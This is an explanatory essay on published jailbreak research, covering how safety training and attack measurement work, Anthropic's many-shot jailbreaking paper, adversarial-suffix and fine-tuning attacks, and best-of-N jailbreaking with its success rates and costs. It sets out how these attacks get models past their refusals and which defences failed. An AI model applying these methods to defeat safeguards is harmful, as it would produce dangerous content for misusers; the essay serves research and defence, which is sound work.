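# Why AI Developers Publish Jailbreak Attacks on Their Own Models

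## What is a jailbreak, and who studied them before developers published their own?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and sells the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their best-known products are large language models, programs that write text in reply to whatever a user types (the prompt). Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. Since 2024, developers have published jailbreaks that work on their own models. The best-known example is probably Anthropic's April 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking. University researchers and ordinary users on social media had already published jailbreaks before then.

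### How a model learns to refuse

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one version of that stage at Anthropic. A person converses with the model, sees two candidate replies at each turn, and marks the more harmful one. Anthropic used thousands of these choices to train a preference model, which gives more harmful replies lower scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards replies with high scores. Refusing a dangerous request reliably scores well, so the model learns to refuse. The same training could make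 the model refuse everything, which would be harmless but useless, so Anthropic also trained the preference model to reward helpfulness.

None of this deletes what the model learned in pretraining. Refusal is a learned tendency that fails for some inputs, and a jailbreak is one of those inputs. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines this more exactly. The attacker starts with a request P that the model would refuse and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original P. The attacker has only a chat window and cannot see the model's internal parameters (its weights).

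A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each. Universality is easy to confuse with transferability, which means that an attack developed on one model also works on another.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers report the strength of a jailbreak as its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets, who decides whether an answer is harmful, and what the test requests ask for.

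An attack's success rate depends partly on how many tries it gets. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 392 times has about a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^392). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, takes the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attacks. One attack had 392 sampled answers per request to choose from, and the other had only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but with such unequal numbers of tries, they don't show which attack is better. The Microsoft team also put 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to a small version of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download, and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful.

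Then somebody has to read the answers. There are usually too many for people, so researchers hand the job to an automated judge: a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with grading instructions. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate it will report, on average, is

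measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if, for example, the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

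Real judges diverge in this way. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges from the research literature on the same 520 answers from Meta's Llama 3, all produced under one attack. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the paper's first author, labelling the answers by hand, got 5.0%. The judge with the lowest rate missed 14 successes that involved misinformation, such as fake news. The judge with the highest rate counted dozens of refusals as successes, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. On Llama 2 the first of these judges gave a higher rate than the second, so the two also disagreed about which model was easier to attack. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single annotator is a weak reference point, but the spread among the judges does not depend on her labels. They also reviewed 76 red-teaming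 papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Giving every judge the same, better language model apparently would not solve the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods, most of them running on one shared model, and they still differ substantially in how closely their judgments match people's.

A cruder error was common in the early literature. Many researchers counted an attack as a success whenever the model did not refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reproduce one attack with a reported 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The model had not refused, but it had not helped anybody either. Their own judge grades usefulness:

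score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Refusals and gibberish both score zero. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a judge that searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new judge was off by 0.01. Souly and colleagues also found that one reason for the gap is that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets a worse answer.

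A high success rate is also poor evidence about a model's safety if the test requests are flawed. Some sets are repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, a popular set. Other sets contain questions that no model could answer, or that no developer forbids. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless.

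Most of this criticism came after the attack papers of 2023. Each paper used its own test requests and way of judging success, so the success rates are good evidence that an attack works, but not that it works better than another.

### What developers published in 2022

Developers wrote about the harmful outputs of their own models well before 2024. They called the work red-teaming, a security term for authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses.

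In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, now part of Google, automated the job. One language model wrote test questions, the company's own chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The rate rose above 40% after the question-writing model was trained with reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had found one approach that worked and kept repeating it. The stated purpose was to find and fix failures before they reached users. The chatbot had no safety training of the kind described above, only a hand-written text that set out how it should behave, so it had few trained refusals to break.

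At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with different safety measures. Among models trained by reinforcement learning, the larger ones were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference for the others. Anthropic then released all 38,961 attacks.

According to the paper, most organisations that do red-teaming have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". An appendix lists the arguments for and against releasing the data. The data could help others build safety classifiers, and few groups could afford to collect it, with crowdworkers alone costing at least $60,000. It could also help someone train a deliberately harmful model, expose unknown weaknesses in existing products, or bring Anthropic bad press. Anthropic decided to release the data after consulting academics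 and people at three other companies, but complained of having had to decide "in a vacuum".

Neither paper introduces a named attack. A paper that does so isolates one method, explains why it gets past safety training, and measures it across many requests, usually on several companies' products. Readers can then reuse the method. The 2022 papers offer a way of testing and many individual failures, all from the developer's own research models. The developer can use those failures as training data for the next version. Ganguli and colleagues came close to introducing a named attack in a few sentences about what they called "roleplay attacks", a class of successful attacks that Anthropic's staff had found privately and that was missing from the released data. They gave no success rate and promised to document more such failures later.

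### The university-led attacks of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were soon sharing jailbreaks for it on social media. Developers acknowledged the jailbreaks and updated their models. The tricks were ad hoc, though, and it was unclear why they worked.

In July 2023, Wei and colleagues at Berkeley proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. They called the first competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that refusing becomes the less likely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

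They tested the idea by building new attacks from it and running them against GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One set of test requests came from the developers' own red-teaming. This set was a hard test because the developers had used such examples to guide safety training. The new attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in that set and on more than 96% of requests overall. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, whatever its quality. Souly and colleagues later objected to this leniency.

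If the diagnosis is right, larger models will not solve the problem. Scale does not remove the conflict between training objectives, and it may widen the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The success of their attacks is decent evidence for the two reasons, but it does not show that there are only two. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two reasons a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes were insufficiently understood.

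In the same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an attack that did not depend on human ingenuity. A computer search over small, freely downloadable models produced text that, when added to a wide range of harmful requests, made the models comply. Surprisingly, the same text often worked on commercial products whose internals the researchers had never seen. Success rates reached 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% against Claude. The rate may have been high for OpenAI's models because one family of the small models had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. (Wan and colleagues later gave the results of this same attack to their eight judges.) The project was only roughly academic, since it came mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a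 non-profit, and two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind.

Another weakness was fine-tuning, the extra training customers use to adapt a model to their own purposes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost below 20 cents, removed its refusals for nearly any request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though by less. Fine-tuning attacks are not strictly jailbreaks as defined above, because the attacker changes the model and not just the input.

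*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, by a different Wei and colleagues, also appeared in October 2023. It uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. As the title indicates, a few examples can push a model towards giving harmful answers or towards refusing to. Many-shot jailbreaking extended the attack to far longer prompts.

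These teams largely practised coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected companies about a weakness before telling the public. Wei and colleagues informed OpenAI and Anthropic, and withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks. Zou and colleagues informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and published their code. Qi and colleagues informed OpenAI.

### Who could test what

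Outside researchers' work depended on how much access a company gave them. If a model had open weights, meaning anyone could download it, they could examine its internals and run any experiment on their own machines. Zou and colleagues needed such models for their search. A paid interface let researchers send prompts in bulk and, at OpenAI, fine-tune some models, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers could reach all other models only through a chat window.

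Companies' terms of service were a further obstacle. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaking. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over research in the public interest. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, however, and researchers could test a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama 2 without risking suspension. In the team's experience, most research therefore focused on OpenAI's and Meta's models, and the weaknesses of other products got less attention.

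This evidence comes partly from Longpre and colleagues' own experience and their conversations with colleagues, and they were arguing for legal protection for outside testers. They also point out that their sample leaves out anyone the rules scared off entirely, so the deterrent effect could well be larger than they describe.

Even so, by March 2024 Longpre and colleagues could cite about twenty papers on weaknesses that external researchers had found in released systems, including attacks that used translation, persuasion or fine-tuning. The common view that outsiders found most of the known weaknesses is plausible but unconfirmed, because Longpre and colleagues did not count what developers had published over the same period. Developers mainly received the reports and updated their models. Others could not easily judge how well the updates worked because, according to Longpre and colleagues,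 no company offered reproducible evaluations of its own safeguards.

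## What did Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking paper show?

Anthropic published its best-known jailbreak on 2 April 2024. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a single prompt with invented examples, or "shots", of an AI assistant answering harmful questions, and put their real question at the end. The models usually refused that question after a few examples but often answered it after hundreds. The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral. Its effectiveness rose with the number of examples, following a simple formula closely enough that the researchers could estimate how long a prompt an attacker would need. Retraining the model made the necessary prompt longer but didn't stop the attack.

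Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the basic trick dated from 2023. Since then, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that announced the paper, Anthropic wrote that the typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay. By the time of the post, some models could take a million tokens or more. According to Anil and colleagues, existing safety training worked against the short version of the attack but failed against the long one.

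### How examples override safety training

The attack uses in-context learning. A user can show a model ten English words with their French translations, type an eleventh English word, and get its translation, because the model continues the pattern.

A many-shot prompt contains many examples of an assistant answering whatever people ask. Safety training makes the model likely to refuse a harmful question, but each example makes it a little more likely to comply, and with enough examples it does. This looks like a case of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues had described the year before, since the model can't both continue the pattern in the prompt and refuse.

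Anil and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result that makes the attack unsurprising. If a model treats its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and updates on that evidence as a perfect statistician would, then for any behaviour the model is capable of, some long enough prompt will bring it out. Real models only approximate this, so the result doesn't show how many examples the attack takes.

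### What the tests found

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model. One set of test questions asked for things that developers' usage policies forbid. A language model wrote about 10,000 of these questions, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. They also used Claude 2.0 to classify the answers as refusals or potentially harmful, prompting it with about a dozen labelled examples. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

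The success rates that Anil and colleagues report for this set rise steeply with the number of examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

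The rates had not levelled off when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens, so the highest figures are not a ceiling.

Another set contained 568 harmless questions, and the attack counted as successful if the model answered with an insult. It succeeded more than 50% of the time with about eight examples and more than 90% of the time with 256.

Anil and colleagues summarize these results by saying the attack "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" and "works consistently with 256 shots". This describes the trend fairly but loosely. Five examples probably produce some insults, since eight produce them more than half the time. "Consistently" is also loose, because violent and hateful requests still failed about 60% of the time at 205 examples.

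To compare companies' models, the researchers used yes/no questions about malevolent personality traits, mainly psychopathy. A model failed if it gave the answers a psychopath would. They tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five adopt the behaviour, with rates close to 100%. Google's models were not included because outsiders could not read the probabilities that the comparison required. The test is good evidence that the weakness was not limited to one company's training, but much weaker evidence about serious misuse, because agreeing with an unpleasant statement is very different from explaining how to make a weapon. Developers have also replaced all five models since then, so the rates describe the systems of 2023 and early 2024.

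A separate test ran the attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests. The best of the earlier attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model succeeded on 2%. The two figures come from different judges, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the difference probably lowered the new attack's score. Anil and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and in 77% of the cases where it disagreed with HarmBench's own labels, HarmBench counted the attack as a success and GPT-4 did not.

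Anil and colleagues consider the objection that someone who can write hundreds of harmful answers doesn't need a model to write one more. They describe an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon but has no such information to put in the examples. They therefore tested prompts whose examples covered different topics from the final question. The attack was weaker in most categories and sometimes failed, but where it worked, it kept improving with more examples. They suggest that a long enough prompt of this kind could become a universal jailbreak, though they did not build one.

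The success rates in these tests measured how often the safety training failed, not how useful the harmful answers were. The judge for the main set separated refusals from potentially harmful answers, so a vague or wrong answer could count as a success. Souly and colleagues criticised other attack papers for the same leniency.

The plain version of the attack also required the paid interface for programmers, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

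### A law for the number of examples

Success rates say little when an attack hardly ever works. In the table above, going from four examples to 16 changes almost nothing for violent content or illegal goods. The model's internal probabilities are more sensitive. A harmful answer may go from a one-in-a-million chance to one in ten thousand without appearing in a few hundred trials. Anil and colleagues therefore measured how probable the model found specific harmful answers, and saw that the results followed

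−E[log P(harmful answer)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- P(harmful answer) is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after reading the examples, and log is the natural logarithm.
- E is an average over many test questions and many selections of examples.
- *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start. Anil and colleagues call it the intercept.
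- *α* is the exponent. It sets how fast the resistance falls as examples are added.
- *K* is a floor. However many examples the attacker adds, the left-hand side never drops below it.

The left-hand side measures resistance, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number and the minus sign makes it positive. A lower value therefore means a stronger attack. A value of 7 corresponds to a probability of roughly one in a thousand, and a value of 1 to about 37%.

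If *K* is zero, this is a power law. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(resistance) = log *C* − *α* × log *n*, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its height is set by log *C* and its slope by *α*.

The power law fits only once there are enough examples. For smaller numbers, Anil and colleagues offer a modified formula in an appendix, with one more adjustable constant, but concede that it may fit better simply because of that constant. They give no error bars, arguing that the same trend across many sets of questions is more valuable than one precise result. That argument reasonably supports the general shape of the trend but does little to justify any particular forecast, because small errors in the exponent lead to large errors in the predicted number of examples.

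### Why the exponent matters most

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Set *K* to zero, and suppose an attack becomes practical when the resistance falls to some level *L*. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of examples the attacker needs:

*n* = (*C* / *L*)^(1/*α*)

If *L* = 1, *C* = 8 and *α* = 0.5, the attacker needs 8² = 64 examples. If the developer doubles *C* to 16, that number rises to 16² = 256. Keeping *C* at 8 and halving *α* to 0.25 instead raises it to 8⁴ = 4,096, and cutting *α* to 0.1 raises it to about a billion.

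Doubling *C* can still protect a model with a limited context window. If the window only has room for 200 examples, a model that fails at 256 is safe in practice, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a product with a fixed window. But windows were growing quickly. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million gives an attacker 250 times as much room, and with *α* = 0.5, a developer would have to raise *C* almost sixteenfold to offset that increase.

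Attackers can also bring *C* back down. Anil and colleagues found that their attack succeeded with shorter prompts when combined with a previously published one. In the invented example, a second attack that halves *C* from 8 to 4 cuts the number of examples needed from 64 to 16. Changing the layout of the invented conversation, as somebody might do to get past a filter, likewise moved the intercept and hardly affected the exponent.

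For these reasons, the researchers argued that a lasting fix has to either lower the exponent towards zero, so that further examples stop helping the attacker, or raise the floor *K*. If the floor were above 1 in the worked example, the attack would fail however many examples the prompt contained.

Larger models were easier to attack. Among five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had larger exponents, so attacks on them needed fewer examples. Anthropic called this particularly concerning because larger models could also do the most harm. The likely explanation is that larger models are better at learning from examples in general. However, for two harmless tasks tested on an older family of Anthropic models, a formula whose exponent did not depend on size also fitted well.

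If the attack is just in-context learning, harmless learning from examples should follow the same kind of law. Anil and colleagues tested six ordinary question-answering tasks on the model that Anthropic had trained further to make Claude 2.0, and performance on each improved as a power law in the number of examples. They treat this as some evidence of a shared mechanism. A shared mechanism would make the weakness harder to remove, because people rely on in-context learning for legitimate work and training it out of the model could make the product worse.

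They also worked out a toy model of the mechanism, in which one component extracts a piece of information from each example and passes on the average. As the number of examples, *n*, grows, the average approaches a fixed value and the remaining random error shrinks. The error is as likely to raise the success rate as lower it, so to a first approximation it cancels out, leaving a term proportional to 1/*n*, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The April version of the paper gave an exponent of 0.5 for ordinary prompts, but the derivation changed before the conference version. The exponent doesn't depend on model size in either version, although the measured exponents mostly did. The toy model therefore makes a power law plausible but can't explain how steep it is, and the researchers left testing it on real models to future work.

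### Attempts at a fix

The simplest fix is to shorten the context window so the examples don't fit, but Anthropic did not want users to lose the benefits of long inputs. The paper covers two other kinds of fix: training the model further and changing the prompt before it reaches the model.

Anil and colleagues first attacked a model at several points during its normal fine-tuning to see whether more ordinary safety training would eventually solve the problem. As training progressed, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same. A single harmful question became less likely to work, but each added example helped the attacker as much as before.

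They then trained models on many-shot prompts. In one experiment, they trained a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to thirty. In another, they used reinforcement learning to penalise harmful replies to such prompts. (The April version of the paper calls the model in that experiment Claude Instant, while the conference version calls it a smaller Claude 2.0 model.) Again the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. In the first experiment, the model stopped gaining anything from examples of good behaviour, presumably because it already behaved well without them, but it kept learning from examples of bad behaviour. None of the training noticeably raised the floor. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that this kind of fix "merely delayed the jailbreak".

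Anil and colleagues say a more fundamental change to fine-tuning might still work against many-shot jailbreaking, although they expect it to be hard to do without damaging the model in other ways.

One of two methods that change the prompt worked much better. The first came from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, the academic paper of October 2023, and reverses the attack by putting examples of refusals before the user's prompt. Anil and colleagues used twenty refusals against an attack with 205 examples, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. They judged that adding more refusals to match longer attacks would be impractical. The second method places a warning before and after the user's prompt that the model may be facing a trick and is free to refuse. This cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

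Anthropic's announcement presents the fall in the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% as the main success. The effect is large, but the result is narrow, and the paper is inconsistent about what the test covered. According to the main text, it covered only one category of harm, deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because the defence test starts from a success rate of 61%. Without any defence, the rate at 205 examples was 73% for deception and averaged 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

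Two per cent of 256 questions is about five answers. The automated judge made mistakes on about 2% of answers, so some of the remaining successes could be measurement errors. The drop from 61% to 54% is small enough that chance may account for some of it.

A more serious gap is that Anil and colleagues did not test whether adding a warning to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless questions or answer them less well. They left this to future work, while Anthropic said it was still studying the trade-off for its newer Claude 3 models. The researchers also tested the warning only against the standard attack, not one adapted to get round it. Anthropic said at the time that it had some mitigations in place and was watching for variations that might escape detection.

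The warning was also only partly Anthropic's idea. Francesco Mosconi, an Anthropic researcher, developed and tested the company's version. The conference version of the paper calls it "closely related" to a 2023 academic defence that reminds the model in the prompt to behave responsibly. The April version describes the warning but does not credit the earlier defence.

### Later work on long prompts

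One of the paper's main negative findings, that fine-tuning did not flatten the slope, did not hold up in a later experiment. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried a similar kind of fine-tuning on a small Llama 3.1 model, and it flattened the slope. Nina Panickssery is also an author of the original paper. Its April version lists her as Nina Rimsky and credits her with working on alternative fixes.

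They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some showed it recovering from a many-shot attack with an appropriate answer, and others were ordinary exchanges included to keep it useful. As a simpler measure, they also removed the special markers that separate speakers from the user's text, so that an attacker has to make up substitutes. Each measure helped, and after fine-tuning, attacks with 48 examples almost never worked. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before, although this kind of training usually makes models refuse more of them.

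The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to thirty, so they were testing whether the protection extended to longer attacks than the model had seen. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and mostly tested with up to 48, so the protection did not have to extend as far. Their model was also much smaller than a commercial one, and larger models tend to be better at learning from examples. On one set of questions, adding examples still moved the fine-tuned model towards failure, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, so they could not check. Their experiment shows that training can lower the exponent over the range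 it covers, but not whether it would do so for a frontier model with a window of a million tokens.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence similar to the academic one that Anil and colleagues had found weak, but it adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's prompt instead of twenty before it. The example stays the same length however long the attack is, so it adds little computation. The tests included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with average prompt lengths between about 2,600 and 5,300 tokens. That is far below the 128,000 to a million tokens these models can take, and the 70,000 or so that Anil and colleagues reached. The method may well work on longer prompts, but results at this length are weak evidence that it does.

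*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) casts more doubt on defences that only change the input. It compares many-shot attacks across different prompt lengths and several types of model, and traces the weakness to basic limits in how models process long texts. It calls for safety mechanisms that work over the whole length of a prompt. This would count against treating the warning text as a permanent solution, even if its 2% attack success rate held up in other tests.

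### Who did the work, and with what

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* has 34 authors, 30 of them affiliated with Anthropic according to the April version. Cem Anil, who led the project, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, who supervised it, were also affiliated with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, also in Toronto. The other four authors were affiliated with Constellation, an AI safety research centre in California, and two of them had second affiliations, one with Stanford and one with Harvard. Deep Ganguli, lead author of Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming paper, took part, as did Ethan Perez, lead author of DeepMind's, who was by then at Anthropic.

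According to the list of contributions in the April version, three of the four outsiders ran the experiments on OpenAI's, Meta's and Mistral's models, and the fourth, Rajashree Agrawal, led the HarmBench test. The paper presents that test under the heading "Independent Replication", which overstates its independence. The people who ran it wrote their own code and carried out the attack slightly differently, so the test does guard against a programming error or a lucky setup. But they were part of the same team and co-wrote the paper. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test an unofficial attempt at replication.

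Anthropic also gave the researchers access to models that a university group would not have had. They wrote the invented exchanges with an unreleased "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They compared several sizes of the same commercial model, attacked a model at different points in its training, and retrained models to test fixes, none of which an outsider with a paid account could do on Claude.

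The attack itself needed much less. Anil and colleagues point out that a freely available model without safety training, or a person working by hand, could have written the exchanges. The HarmBench test needed only public data and the interfaces that Anthropic and OpenAI sold to customers. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law on a model that anybody can download.

The paper appeared later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that asks authors to complete a checklist about their methods. The answer was "No" to the questions on whether others could reproduce the main results, whether the data and code were open, and whether the paper gave full experimental settings, error bars and computing costs. The main reason, except for the error bars, was that the experiments used proprietary models, data or code. Other researchers could confirm that many-shot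 jailbreaking worked and followed a power law, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the effect of model size within the Claude family and the failure of retraining on the company's own models.

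## What did the best-of-N jailbreaking paper show, and whose work was it?

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the other well-known jailbreak paper of 2024, was mostly the work of people outside the large developers, and the research needed no access to a company's unreleased models. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent a model the same harmful request repeatedly, with small random changes each time, until it gave a harmful answer. The *N* is the number of attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the method worked on 89% of the test requests against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

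### Why a refused request may succeed later

A language model works out a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

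1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Even a small *p* is enough for an attacker who keeps trying, as in the earlier example of 392 tries.

Hughes and colleagues randomly varied each request instead of resending it unchanged, which would have relied only on randomness in the model's output. They changed the spelling and capitalisation of written requests, the appearance of requests shown as images, and the sound of spoken ones, while keeping the request recognisable. None of these changes gives the model a reason to comply. They may work through mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, because safety training probably includes few requests in such odd forms.

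The team came across the attack while red-teaming models that accept speech. Single changes to the audio, such as a different pitch or background noise, raised the success rate by about five percentage points at most. Combining changes at random and trying many times worked much better.

### The test and its results

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark also used in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. For each request, the researchers sent altered versions until one succeeded or they reached the limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o graded the answers using HarmBench's instructions, and the researchers then read every answer it flagged as a successful jailbreak.

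This review was necessary because repeated attempts magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will almost certainly flag at least one in a set of 10,000, and the attack will seem to have worked on a request that the model never fulfilled. When a run had stopped at a false success, the researchers did not resume it, so the request counted as a failure even if a later attempt might have worked. This probably makes the reported rates a little too low, and Hughes and colleagues say it is why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seem to level off.

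| Model | Text, 100 attempts | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 95% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 64% | 46% | 71% |

Of 159 plain requests, each tried once, one succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.6%) and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

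Most of the successes against the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, compared with between 22% and 30% of those against Gemini. The researchers estimated that a 100-attempt run against Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $14 and a 10,000-attempt run about $1,350, so spending roughly a hundred times as much produced less than twice as many successful jailbreaks. Against GPT-4o, $9 was enough to succeed on about half the requests.

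Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model in the table. Audio attacks were not consistently less successful than text, and against Gemini 1.5 Pro their success rate was about ten percentage points higher.

Hughes and colleagues also attacked two systems with stronger defences. One was a version of Llama 3 trained with "circuit breakers", a method meant to interrupt a harmful answer as the model produces it. The attack succeeded on 52% of the requests, against 94% for a similar Llama model without the defence. The other was Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed protections. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of the requests, but that figure alone would have been misleading, because a version adapted to Cygnet succeeded on 67%.

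The researchers also combined their method with many-shot jailbreaking. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combination needed 22 to 28 times fewer attempts to match the success rate their method alone reached after 6,000 (the paper gives slightly different counts in two places). Many-shot jailbreaking alone, with 100 examples, succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. It had reached 31% against the older Claude 2.0. Anthropic may have made its models more resistant since then, but the two tests also used different examples and requests.

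### What the variations add

On every model tested, varying the request worked better than repeating it. After 500 attempts with text, the success rate of varied requests was 3.5 times that of unchanged ones for two of the three main models and 22 times for the third.

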